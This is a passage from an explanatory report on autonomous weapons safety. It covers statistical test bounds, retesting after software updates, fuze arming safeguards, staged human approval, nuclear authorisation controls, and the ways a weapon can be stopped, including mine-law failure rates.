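| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

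A record of 300 test flights without a mistake would still be compatible with 50 wrong attacks across a fleet of 5,000 drones. Lowering that figure to one would take 15,000 error-free trials, three times the size of the fleet. MIL-STD-882 describes an accident as "improbable" when its probability is below about one in a million. Supporting that claim through testing alone would take three million error-free trials.

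A single wrong attack in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Engineers would presumably fix the fault, but the corrected drone is a new version, and the earlier flights count towards its record only if the fix changed nothing else that matters.

Error rates also depend on whether a trial means one object examined or one whole flight. A rate that is low for a single image can be unacceptable for a weapon that searches a whole district. Suppose the software wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 harmless objects it examines, and a typical flight takes it past 200 of them. The chance of a wrong attack is then about 2 per cent per flight, or roughly 100 wrong attacks in 5,000 flights.

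Testers can reduce the number of flights they need by choosing the combinations of conditions that reveal the most, or by using Bayesian statistics to combine new results with earlier evidence. Earlier evidence justifies fewer flights only if it is relevant. A simulator might complete 30,000 runs overnight without a failure, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the software in the simulated world.

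The Department of Defense guidebook also allows weaker evidence about the rest of the software if testers have validated an onboard monitor that blocks unacceptable actions. This works well for limits that are easy to measure, such as a boundary on a map. But a monitor that has to determine whether a vehicle is a howitzer has the same recognition problem as the software it checks.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

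The 3/*n* bound applies only if the trials are independent and resemble a random sample of the occasions on which soldiers will use the weapon. Three hundred flights over the same howitzers on the same sunny afternoon provide much less information than 300 independent trials. If testers divide 300 failure-free flights equally among ten kinds of surroundings, the 30 flights in each kind give an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate there. A force that fights mainly in one kind, such as towns, cannot rely on the 1 per cent bound from all 300 flights.

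Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described such a failure in 2021, according to the news site Defense One. Developers had given an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. They then tested it on data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. He did not give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the example does not show which change caused the errors. The high confidence matters as much as the errors, because an operator would have had no warning and a rule that permits attacks only above a certain confidence could have let the errors through.

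Deliberately deceiving a detection system can cost less than a new sensor. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days training it on US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, so it missed Marines who moved or looked different. This was an informal trial of an experimental system, and the Marines would not have fooled a human guard so easily.

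More trials of the same kind cannot solve the problem of an enemy that adapts. Suppose wooden decoys always fool the howitzer drone but appear in only one test flight in a hundred, so the overall failure rate in testing is 1 per cent. Once the enemy discovers that decoys work, it can put them everywhere, and most of the drones will hit decoys. If it places them beside occupied houses, the strikes will also kill civilians.

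Testers can search for such weaknesses by acting as the enemy. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but it does not give a failure rate, because the testers choose conditions to make the weapon fail. A weapon needs both kinds of test, and neither covers a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

### Testing again after an update

Engineers may retrain the drone's software in response to a new decoy, so the updated drone is no longer the same system they tested. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires "appropriate" checks that changes made after initial operational testing have not weakened critical safety features. Testers use automated tools where they can and look for new "operating states", or conditions the weapon can be in. Each new or revised state needs tests tailored to it. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, for example from searching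 to attacking, the director of operational testing may order another operational test of the whole system.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version was worded more strictly. It required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether an update has broken something that used to work, and testing of every new or revised state. The 2023 version instead requires the "best-available" methods and leaves more of the follow-up testing for the director to order. This lets testers concentrate on important changes, but makes the rule depend more on the director's office.

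The focus on operating states could also miss a serious change in what a drone identifies as a target. After retraining, the drone may still search, track and attack in the same order but mistake a different set of vehicles for howitzers. According to the Department of Defense manual, several training runs on the same data can produce different models. A safe approach would be to repeat the recognition tests after every retraining, including on objects that the old version identified correctly.

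The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests once a weapon is in service. Testers must help detect "data drift", a gradual change in what the sensors encounter, and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual concentrates on models trained with labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The directive would still cover a drone that learned its search tactics by trial and error, but the manual's detailed procedures would not.

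AI now also helps write the updates. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction also requires continuous monitoring of AI-enabled capabilities against performance benchmarks during operation. If AI increases the number of updates, human reviewers and testers will have more to check.

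The directive's requirement that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly conflicts with the need for testing. A quick correction is valuable when a known fault is endangering people, but one made in two days leaves little time for trials. A crew may be safer using the drone only in its semi-autonomous mode until testers have examined the new version.

### The cuts at the operational test office

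Much of this depends on DOT&E, whose director is independent of the services that buy the weapons. The services' own agencies usually run the tests. The office sets standards, approves test plans and evaluates the results for major programmes and any others that the department designates for its oversight. A cheap loitering munition might not be a major programme, in which case the office would approve its test plan only if the department had designated it.

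In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and end its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant work not required by law, and said this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

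The official argument has some merit, because each service has its own testers and a second layer of review can repeat their work. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon. An independent office is most useful when a programme is late and its managers are tempted to leave out the hardest test. Autonomous weapons also increase the office's workload, because it decides whether to retest them after updates and has to extend its manual to newer kinds of AI. The size of the cut does not show which tests, if any, the office has dropped. Two months before the order, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Safe and Effective* (2025), which called rigorous methods for testing military AI "more critical than ever".

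### Testing in combat

Ukraine has gone furthest in using the battlefield as a test site. In July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed organisation for defence technology, invited foreign companies to send new weapons for testing at the front, as Reuters reported. The companies train Ukrainian soldiers online and receive reports on how their products perform. The programme covers many kinds of weapon, most of them not autonomous.

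Those who favour early use can argue that long trials test weapons against outdated threats. Jamming methods and decoys can change within weeks, while a formal test programme may take years. No test range reproduces a real electronic battle, and soldiers at the front soon learn whether a drone works. Delay also leads to more deaths if troops must fight with worse weapons in the meantime. For a country under invasion, these are strong reasons to accept more risk than a peacetime army would.

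Combat has exposed faults that earlier tests missed or that makers had not yet corrected. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that some of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed or missed their targets in Ukraine, and that the soldiers using them had stopped doing so in 2024. Anduril replied that frequent failure is part of its method of rapid development. A crew notices a crash or a missed target at once.

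Wrong attacks are harder to detect. A drone that strikes out of radio contact destroys its own records, and the crew may assume it hit a howitzer when it hit a tractor. Suppose 200 combat flights produce no known wrong attack. The 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the rate of wrong attacks, but only if observers would have noticed every one. If they would have noticed only half, the bound doubles to 3 per cent. A force therefore learns more from front-line use about whether a weapon works than about whether it is safe for bystanders, who have not consented to the risk.

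The case for early use is much stronger if the software does not yet choose the targets. A force could field the howitzer drone in its semi-autonomous mode and record what the software would have attacked on its own. Three thousand such flights would test the software 3,000 times against a real enemy without letting it choose any attacks. Analysts would have to establish afterwards what each object was. The flights would also come from places where the radio link worked, while a force wants the autonomous mode mainly for places where the link fails.

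## How does a weapon move from safe to armed, and who decides at each step?

People decide whether to issue, program, launch and activate an autonomous weapon, but its fuze arms the warhead automatically when it detects certain physical conditions. Each step guards against different mistakes, and only a few steps can prevent an attack on the wrong object.

### One drone from storage to impact

Suppose senior officials have approved the howitzer drone for service, but only in areas without civilians and for flights of up to 40 minutes. An artillery unit wants to send one into a wooded valley where it believes the enemy has hidden guns. The table shows the eight steps the drone goes through. The order varies among real weapons. For example, some loitering munitions arm only when they begin the final dive.

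| Step | Who or what must agree | Information available | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to a unit | Ammunition depot and receiving unit | Condition and software version, nothing about the target | Yes |
| Loading of mission and target profile | Operator, and a second crew member who checks the entries | Search area, time limit, type of target, recent intelligence | Yes |
| Order permitting use | Commander with the necessary authority, often with legal advice | Reports on the guns and on civilians, perhaps hours old | Yes, until launch |
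| Launch | Crew leader | Whether the order still stands, the airspace is clear and the drone passes its self-checks | No, though the crew may be able to recall the drone |
| Arming | Fuze | Signs of a real launch, distance from the crew | In some designs |
| Start of target search (activation) | Operator, or software at a preset boundary | Position and time, and live video if the radio link works | Yes, while the link works |
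| Target selection | Software | Sensor readings and how closely they match the profile | Only if a supervisor has a link and enough time |
| Final attack | Software | Position of the chosen object | For a few seconds, if at all |

When loading the mission, the crew decides most of what the drone will attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) divides control measures into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision by a person. A mission file can limit the weapon but cannot keep civilians out of the valley, so someone has to confirm that none are there or likely to arrive during the flight.

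The errors the second crew member can catch depend on how they check. If both people read the coordinates from the same sheet, the checker can catch a typing error but not a mistake on the sheet. A checker who uses the original intelligence report to plot the search area on a separate map could catch both.

The start of the search is an important step because the operator may have information that the commander lacked when giving the order. For example, an operator who watches live video before sending the command to search may see refugees on the valley road and hold the drone back. The drone is an autonomous weapon whether the operator or the software starts the search, but if the software starts it when the drone crosses a preset line, the last human decision is the launch.

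Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, count prioritisation among the "critical functions" that the software then performs. Prioritisation matters when the drone finds two howitzers, one in an open field and one beside a barn where a family is sheltering. If the software ranks targets only by how closely they match its profile, it may attack the one beside the barn.

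Other loitering munitions keep a person involved for longer. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could follow a chosen target after losing contact, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. With the howitzer drone, the last human decision could come half an hour before impact.

### How a fuze keeps a warhead safe

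A fuze detonates a warhead at the right moment and must prevent it from detonating earlier. In a common mechanical design, a barrier separates a small, sensitive charge from the main explosive until arming removes it. If the small charge goes off by accident before then, the barrier stops it from setting off the main explosive.

The US safety standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent arming by itself. A different physical condition must release each feature, and at least one of those conditions must arise after the launch has begun. In an artillery shell, acceleration in the barrel can release one feature and rapid spin the other. A shell that falls off a truck gets a sharp jolt but does not spin thousands of times a minute, so the second feature still prevents arming. The fuze must also delay arming until the weapon is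 too far away for an explosion to endanger the crew.

Under the standard, the chance that a fuze arms or fires before the arming sequence begins must be no more than about one in a million. Trials of whole fuzes can hardly demonstrate such a low rate, so engineers calculate it largely from the failure rates of the parts. If two features each fail once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times.

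That multiplication is wrong if one cause can disable both features. Let *p* be the failure probability of each feature and *β* the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other. The probability that both fail is then roughly

*βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*².

If each feature fails once in 1,000 times (*p*) and 10 per cent of those failures have a shared cause that disables both (*β*), both fail about once in 10,000 times. That is a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. Adding a third feature vulnerable to the same shared causes would barely help.

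Independent arming conditions are harder to achieve on small drones. These drones leave the launcher gently and do not spin, so a launch can resemble rough handling. Designers can use airspeed and distance flown as signs of a real launch. But if the flight computer reports both to the fuze, one software fault could satisfy both conditions while the drone is still on the ground. Using a separate sensor for each condition removes that danger.

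In July 1967, an electrical surge fired a rocket from an aircraft parked on the carrier USS Forrestal. A safety pin and a rule against connecting the firing cable before the aircraft reached the catapult should each have prevented this. The US Navy's investigation found that crews had been connecting cables early, and that the pin was probably out as well. Either shortcut alone would have left the other safeguard in place. The rocket crossed the deck and hit another aircraft's fuel tank. Its warhead did not detonate, because the safety mechanism in its fuze worked, but burning fuel set off nearby bombs and 134 people died.

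A fuze mainly protects the crew and others near the launch site. It responds to motion and distance and has no information about the target, so it will arm whether the target is military or civilian.

### Orders that widen or narrow permission

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom a military may use force. They can change what a weapon may do without changing its hardware. A rule might require a general's permission for each drone launch, or bar attacks within 500 metres of a hospital.

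US and NATO rules also differ in how they treat weapons they do not mention. US commanders may generally use any lawful weapon that a superior has not restricted, while NATO rules generally list what a force is permitted to do. If no rule covers the howitzer drone, a US unit might be free to launch it when a unit under NATO rules would have to ask permission.

Air-defence commanders use a simpler set of orders, known as weapon-control states, which they can vary by area or type of aircraft.

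| State | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | Do not fire |
| Tight | Aircraft identified as hostile | Do not fire |
| Free | Any aircraft not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

The choice between "tight" and "free" determines who is at risk when an aircraft's identity is uncertain. "Free" endangers an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, while "tight" may let an enemy aircraft that conceals its identity get through and bomb the people the battery protects. Commanders therefore tend to reserve "free" for airspace where they expect no friendly or civilian aircraft.

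A change of orders takes effect only when it reaches the person or machine that will act on it. If a ceasefire begins 20 minutes into the howitzer drone's flight, headquarters can tell the crew within moments, but a drone beyond radio contact will continue under the old permission.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Operating modes determine how much of the engagement the machine performs, and are separate from the weapon-control states that limit which aircraft a crew may attack. In manual mode, operators carry out the main steps themselves. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement, but a person must act before the weapon fires. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

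Crews of ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for defending ships, can set criteria in advance for how it responds to threats. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how they write "doctrine statements", which specify features such as a threat's speed, altitude and heading, and choose a mode for each statement. A captain can allow automatic fire against objects that behave like incoming missiles and require a person's decision for everything else. Aegis also has a key-operated switch that, when off, blocks firing in every mode, so a mistaken doctrine statement cannot cause a launch.

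Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, also has semi-automatic and automatic modes. The automatic mode is most useful against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew only seconds to respond. But Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 while operating largely automatically.

Modes and control states can reinforce each other. If a crew cannot identify an aircraft, or does nothing, a weapon under "tight" in semi-automatic mode will not fire at it, but one under "free" in automatic mode may. A commander who changes one setting should therefore reconsider the other, especially if different officers control them.

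### The 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has also reconsidered who may initiate the steps before an attack. In April 2026 it approved, but did not publish, a new version of joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that the US armed forces share on choosing and attacking targets. Bloomberg disclosed the revision in June. According to Amoussou's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report in the Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a human operator initiates each action under existing procedures, but the revision envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

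A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from operations. A defence official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

That assurance is compatible with the new text, because starting a step is different from approving an attack. AI might redirect a surveillance drone for a second look at a suspected gun, which would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong. It might also draft a strike proposal and send it to a commander. The commander could still refuse, but the AI would have influenced which targets the commander considered and in what order. Amoussou's account does not specify which steps AI could start, or whether a supervisor's silence would count as consent.

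Doctrine guides how forces operate but does not replace the senior review in Directive 3000.09. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they can use AI.

### Nuclear weapons as the fullest case

US nuclear weapons have the most elaborate system of staged authorisation. They must work if the president orders their use and must never detonate otherwise, but safeguards against theft or accident can make them less dependable in war.

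The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical equipment. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a crew or a thief from arming the weapon without a code from higher authority. President Kennedy ordered these locks for US weapons in Europe in 1962, partly out of concern that allied troops or a rogue crew might use the weapons.

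To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground launch centre check that the order is authentic and turn their keys together. A second launch centre must normally do the same. After launch, the warhead cannot arm until its sensors detect the forces of a real flight.

An accident in January 1961 showed that one event could satisfy most of the safeguards on an earlier generation of bomb. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The break-up was physically much like a deliberate drop for one of them, so that bomb went through several arming steps and opened its parachute. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

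People can also weaken a lock to avoid delay. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' launch-enabling codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code. A lock with a code that everyone knows would pass an inspection but would not prevent unauthorised use.

These steps give strong protection against theft and unauthorised use but very little against a mistaken order from the president. The president alone may order a nuclear attack and does not need anyone's consent. Launch officers check only whether the order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

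The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In 2026 a Senate committee went further and approved text that would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The text does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, so software could still influence the president's options.

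### What carries over to cheap drones

Fuze safety carries over best to autonomous weapons because it works without a person or a radio link, and mass production can spread the cost of its design over thousands of weapons. The main obstacle is wartime improvisation. Soldiers and workshops in Ukraine have fitted many small drones with makeshift warheads, which may have no proper fuze.

Coded locks can be partly adapted to drones. A drone whose link the enemy has jammed could not receive a code from headquarters in mid-flight. Britain faces a similar problem with its nuclear submarines, whose crews can reportedly launch without a code from ashore because an attack might destroy the command that would send it. A drone's lock can avoid this problem by requiring authorisation before launch. The howitzer drone could be built to accept a mission file only if two authorised people had signed it digitally,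 and the permission could expire after a few hours. An enemy who captured an unused drone would then have trouble turning it against its owners. But the army would have to distribute and protect keys across many front-line units, where exhausted soldiers might share them, and a crew that lost its keys could not use its drones.

A small team could apply a two-person rule to thousands of drone launches spread over several weeks, though the number of drones is the usual objection to such a rule. An army that uses 5,000 drones over 50 days launches an average of 100 a day. If two people spend ten minutes on each launch, the work takes about 33 person-hours a day, which a team of five could cover. The rule is much harder to apply to a swarm of 200 that must launch together, and harder still if people have to approve each target in flight.

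An army can save effort by checking the target profile once and loading it into every drone. Two people could then spend a week checking a file that 5,000 drones will use, but a mistake they miss will be in all 5,000. Nuclear weapons are rare, guarded, and handled by specially screened staff, while conventional crews may launch drones every day under fire. Each uneventful launch makes the next check seem less necessary.

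### When another approval adds safety

A weapon that needs five approvals is not necessarily safer than one that needs two. Suppose staff propose 1,000 attacks, ten of which are wrong, and each approver notices 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Approvers | Wrong attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|
| One, who can stop any attack | 2 |
| Three with independent information, each able to stop any attack | 0.08 |
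| Three who rely on the same screen and miss the same errors | 2 |
| Three with independent information, whose objections succeed half the time | 2.16 |

The figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to other figures. Adding two approvers with the same information and blind spots as the first prevents no additional mistakes. Three well-informed approvers whom a superior overrules half the time prevent slightly fewer mistakes than a single approver whose refusal is final.

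The two-person rule shows that a second approver can be useful without new information. A second launch officer who knows no more about the target than the first can still block a colleague who tries to launch without an order. A second person with the same facts can also catch a slip, such as a wrong digit in the coordinates. New information is essential when everyone has acted correctly on a false belief, for example that the valley is empty. In every case, the approver needs the power to refuse, because noticing a mistake does not help if they cannot stop the attack.

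A commander's power to decide depends on time as well as rank. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard applies to a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in under 90 seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, imagines an officer who authorises a strike under similar pressure. The system records her approval, but the group considers her "in the loop in name only".

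Recent operations have come close to that pace. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. A single team handling them in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many teams presumably worked at once, and some had probably studied their targets long before, so the actual time per target is unknown.

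A strike during that period hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to the latest reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation by August. If the reporting is right, someone had the relevant information but could not delay the strike.

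Several Senate bills from 2026 would require human authorisation for the use of force or a means of overriding the weapon system. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require that operators be able to activate, terminate or disable the system. According to Just Security, the bills do not settle how much time, information and independence an approver needs. Those conditions are harder to write into law than a requirement for a signature, because they differ between defending a ship under missile attack and carrying out a planned strike on a bridge.

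Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a request to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late. Their point applies well to the howitzer drone, since nobody at the launcher can correct a bad target profile. But the information behind an early decision can be out of date by the time of the strike. The refugees, for example, may not reach the valley road until after the launch, and the only person in the drone's sequence who can see them is an operator with live video at the start of the search.

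Jamming can stop that operator's commands from reaching the drone. The army could program the drone to turn back if it reaches the edge of the search area and receives no command, but then the army could not use the drone wherever the enemy jams the link.

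## What stops a weapon after it has been activated?

An operator's order can stop an active weapon if it arrives in time and the weapon can still respond to it. Otherwise, stopping the weapon depends on what people built in or set before launch. Each method depends on different conditions and can fail in different ways.

| Means of stopping | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's order | An attentive operator, a working link, enough time | The enemy jams the link, or the operator notices too late |
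| Time limit | A clock | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
| Area limit | Accurate knowledge of position | False satellite signals mislead the weapon |
| Lost-link rule | A safe place to go or a safe thing to do | The weapon continues an attack its operator would have stopped |
| Self-destruction | A timer and a detonator | The weapon remains as a dud, or the blast hurts people nearby |
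| Self-deactivation | A part that runs down and that the fuze needs | The fuze still works without that part |

### Orders to stop

Air-defence crews distinguish between stopping further shots and stopping missiles already in the air. In US usage, "cease engagement" ends the firing sequence against one target, but missiles in flight continue towards it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and also to prevent missiles in flight from hitting, if the equipment allows it. With a gun such as Phalanx, either order can prevent only further shots, because nobody can steer a shell after it leaves the barrel.

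The operators of some loitering munitions can call off an attack during the final dive. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" that lets the operator break off shortly before impact. The howitzer drone's operator could do the same if the video link still worked and the drone had enough height to pull up.

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions. Its AI principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, points out that the 2012 exemption covered only weapons located with people, who could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that defend a base or ship from elsewhere over a network. A remote crew may be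 unable to shut down a faulty weapon if the same fault or an attack has disabled the network.

The stop command needs protection from forgery, because an enemy who could imitate it might shut down a battery in the middle of an attack with one radio message. The army must therefore encrypt the command and make the weapon verify the sender, so a unit without the right keys cannot stop its own weapon.

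Designers also have to choose what a drone does when it receives no signal from its operator. It can continue until it receives an order to stop, or it can stop unless it receives fresh permission at set intervals, such as every 30 seconds. If an enemy jams the signal, the operator loses control of the first kind of drone, while the second kind stops, which protects both bystanders and the enemy's guns.

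### Limits on time and area

The 2012 US rule required a weapon to break off an engagement or consult its operator if it could not finish within the intended time. The 2023 text added the intended area. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, concludes from this addition that the Defense Department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography. The 2023 text also softened the standard of proof by requiring testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, rather than to "ensure" it.

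The directive does not set a maximum time or area. These limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, so a 40-minute search and a two-day search could both comply.

A shorter flight leaves less time for the situation to change. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that civilians enter the howitzer drone's valley in any ten-minute period, independent of other periods. The chance that they enter at some point is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, over 40 minutes, and 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent, over four hours. A clock needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation, so a time limit is the hardest of these limits for an enemy to defeat from a distance.

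An area limit works only as well as the drone's estimate of its position. Jammers can block satellite navigation, and false signals can make the drone miscalculate where it is. It can instead navigate by motion sensors or by comparing the ground with stored images, but errors may build up. Suppose the estimate could be wrong by 300 metres in any direction and the permitted area is a square four kilometres wide. To be sure of staying inside, the drone would have to keep 300 metres from every edge, leaving a square 3.4 kilometres wide to search, about 28 per cent less ground. A commander who wants to search the whole square would be tempted to draw the boundary further out, which could bring a nearby village inside the permitted area.

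A crew using Britain's Brimstone anti-armour missile can program it to start searching only after it reaches a chosen area and to destroy itself if it finds no target there. The crew still has to choose an area where anything resembling a tank is likely to be an enemy tank.

### When the radio link fails

A drone can detect a lost link when regular messages stop arriving, but it may not be able to determine whether the cause is jamming, a hill or the destruction of its control station. Its crew can program it to climb and try to reconnect, circle, fly home, land or destroy itself. They can also let it finish an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, or keep searching for targets by itself.

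Even a fallback that seems safe, such as returning to base when contact is lost, depends on working software. In August 2010 an unarmed US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost contact with its operators in Maryland, and a software fault prevented it from returning to base. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

In 2012, the Department of Defense required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapons would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore finish its attack on a chosen tank but could not look for another.

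The Department of Defense left this sentence out of the 2023 text. The definitions lead to much the same result, because a weapon meant to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it is not semi-autonomous. But the old sentence told engineers how the weapon had to behave if it lost contact. The current definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage and is less specific about what happens when something goes wrong. The update that the White House ordered in 2026 could restore the older wording.

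Neither version requires an autonomous weapon to stop just because it loses its communications link. The howitzer drone could lose contact after five minutes and keep searching for the remaining 35 minutes, provided it stayed in the valley and its orders allowed this. The 2023 text lists degraded communications as a cause of failure, but designers may reduce the resulting risk in ways other than an automatic abort.

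### What mine law requires

Mines were the first weapons for which states agreed rules on stopping without a person's intervention. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but states have more than a century of experience with these rules. According to the ICRC, armed forces have used mines far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences".

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid contact mines that later drifted into shipping lanes. China's delegate to the 1907 peace conference at The Hague reported that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they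 miss.

The convention is weaker on mines that remain anchored. It requires states to do their "utmost" to make these harmless after a limited time, but sets no fixed deadline. States that lacked suitable mechanisms in 1907 only had to convert their mines as soon as possible. The rule for loose mines has not eliminated the danger either. In September 2022 a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea.

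Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, replaced general duties with maximum failure rates for some landmines. It requires a self-destruction mechanism, which blows the mine up, and self-deactivation, which makes the mine inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, irreversibly runs down. The rates apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or similar means scatter from a distance, and to those that soldiers place outside marked and guarded areas. For mines that soldiers place inside such an area, a fence and sentries can replace the two mechanisms.

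Manufacturers must design the covered mines so that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Let *a* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *b* the failure rate of the backup. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the share still working is *ab*. At the highest permitted value of *a*,

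0.10 × *b* ≤ 0.001, which gives *b* ≤ 0.01.

The backup may therefore fail at most 1 per cent of the time. A mine with more reliable self-destruction could have a less reliable backup. For example, if only 5 per cent of the mines failed to self-destruct, the backup could fail 2 per cent of the time.

If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain unexploded after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days. The other 990 would no longer work as mines but would still contain explosive. A deminer usually cannot tell which ten are live and must treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

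The result changes if the mechanisms do not fail independently. Suppose the backup fails in 1 per cent of all mines but in 5 per cent of those that have failed to self-destruct, perhaps because damp damages both mechanisms. Fifty mines would then still work after 120 days, five times the limit. A shared battery can instead reduce the number of working mines, because if it dies early, the mine cannot self-destruct but an electrically powered fuze cannot set it off either.

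### Promised and observed failure rates

Self-destruct mechanisms have sometimes failed much more often in the field than manufacturers and armed forces promised. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that US forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's stated reliability of 99.99 per cent implied about 12 duds. A contractor that cleared the US sector in Kuwait, one of seven sectors, found almost 2,000 duds.

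That is about 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, more than 160 times the expected number. The rate is still within the 10 per cent that Amended Protocol II later allowed for failed self-destruction. The count alone does not show whether the mines would have met the limit of one in 1,000, because that limit covers only mines that still work, and many of the duds may have been inert.

Israel's M85 submunition, a small bomb released by a cluster shell, had a self-destruct mechanism that was supposed to leave no more than about 1 per cent unexploded. For their 2007 study *M85*, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites from the 2006 war in Lebanon and found a failure rate of around 10 per cent. They argued that acceptance tests did not reproduce combat conditions.

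States have drawn different conclusions from this record. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows sensor-guided munitions only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The ICRC classes sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so this treaty already requires both mechanisms for one kind of autonomous weapon.

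An empty battery is a poor substitute for self-deactivation in a drone. The drone comes down, but its warhead may still explode if the fuze works mechanically or has stored enough electricity to fire. In addition to the features that keep the warhead safe before launch, designers can make the fuze lose its charge after a set time. They would then need to test fuzes recovered from drones that had crashed in mud, snow and trees, because those are the crashes in which the mechanism matters.

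### No state is safe in every situation

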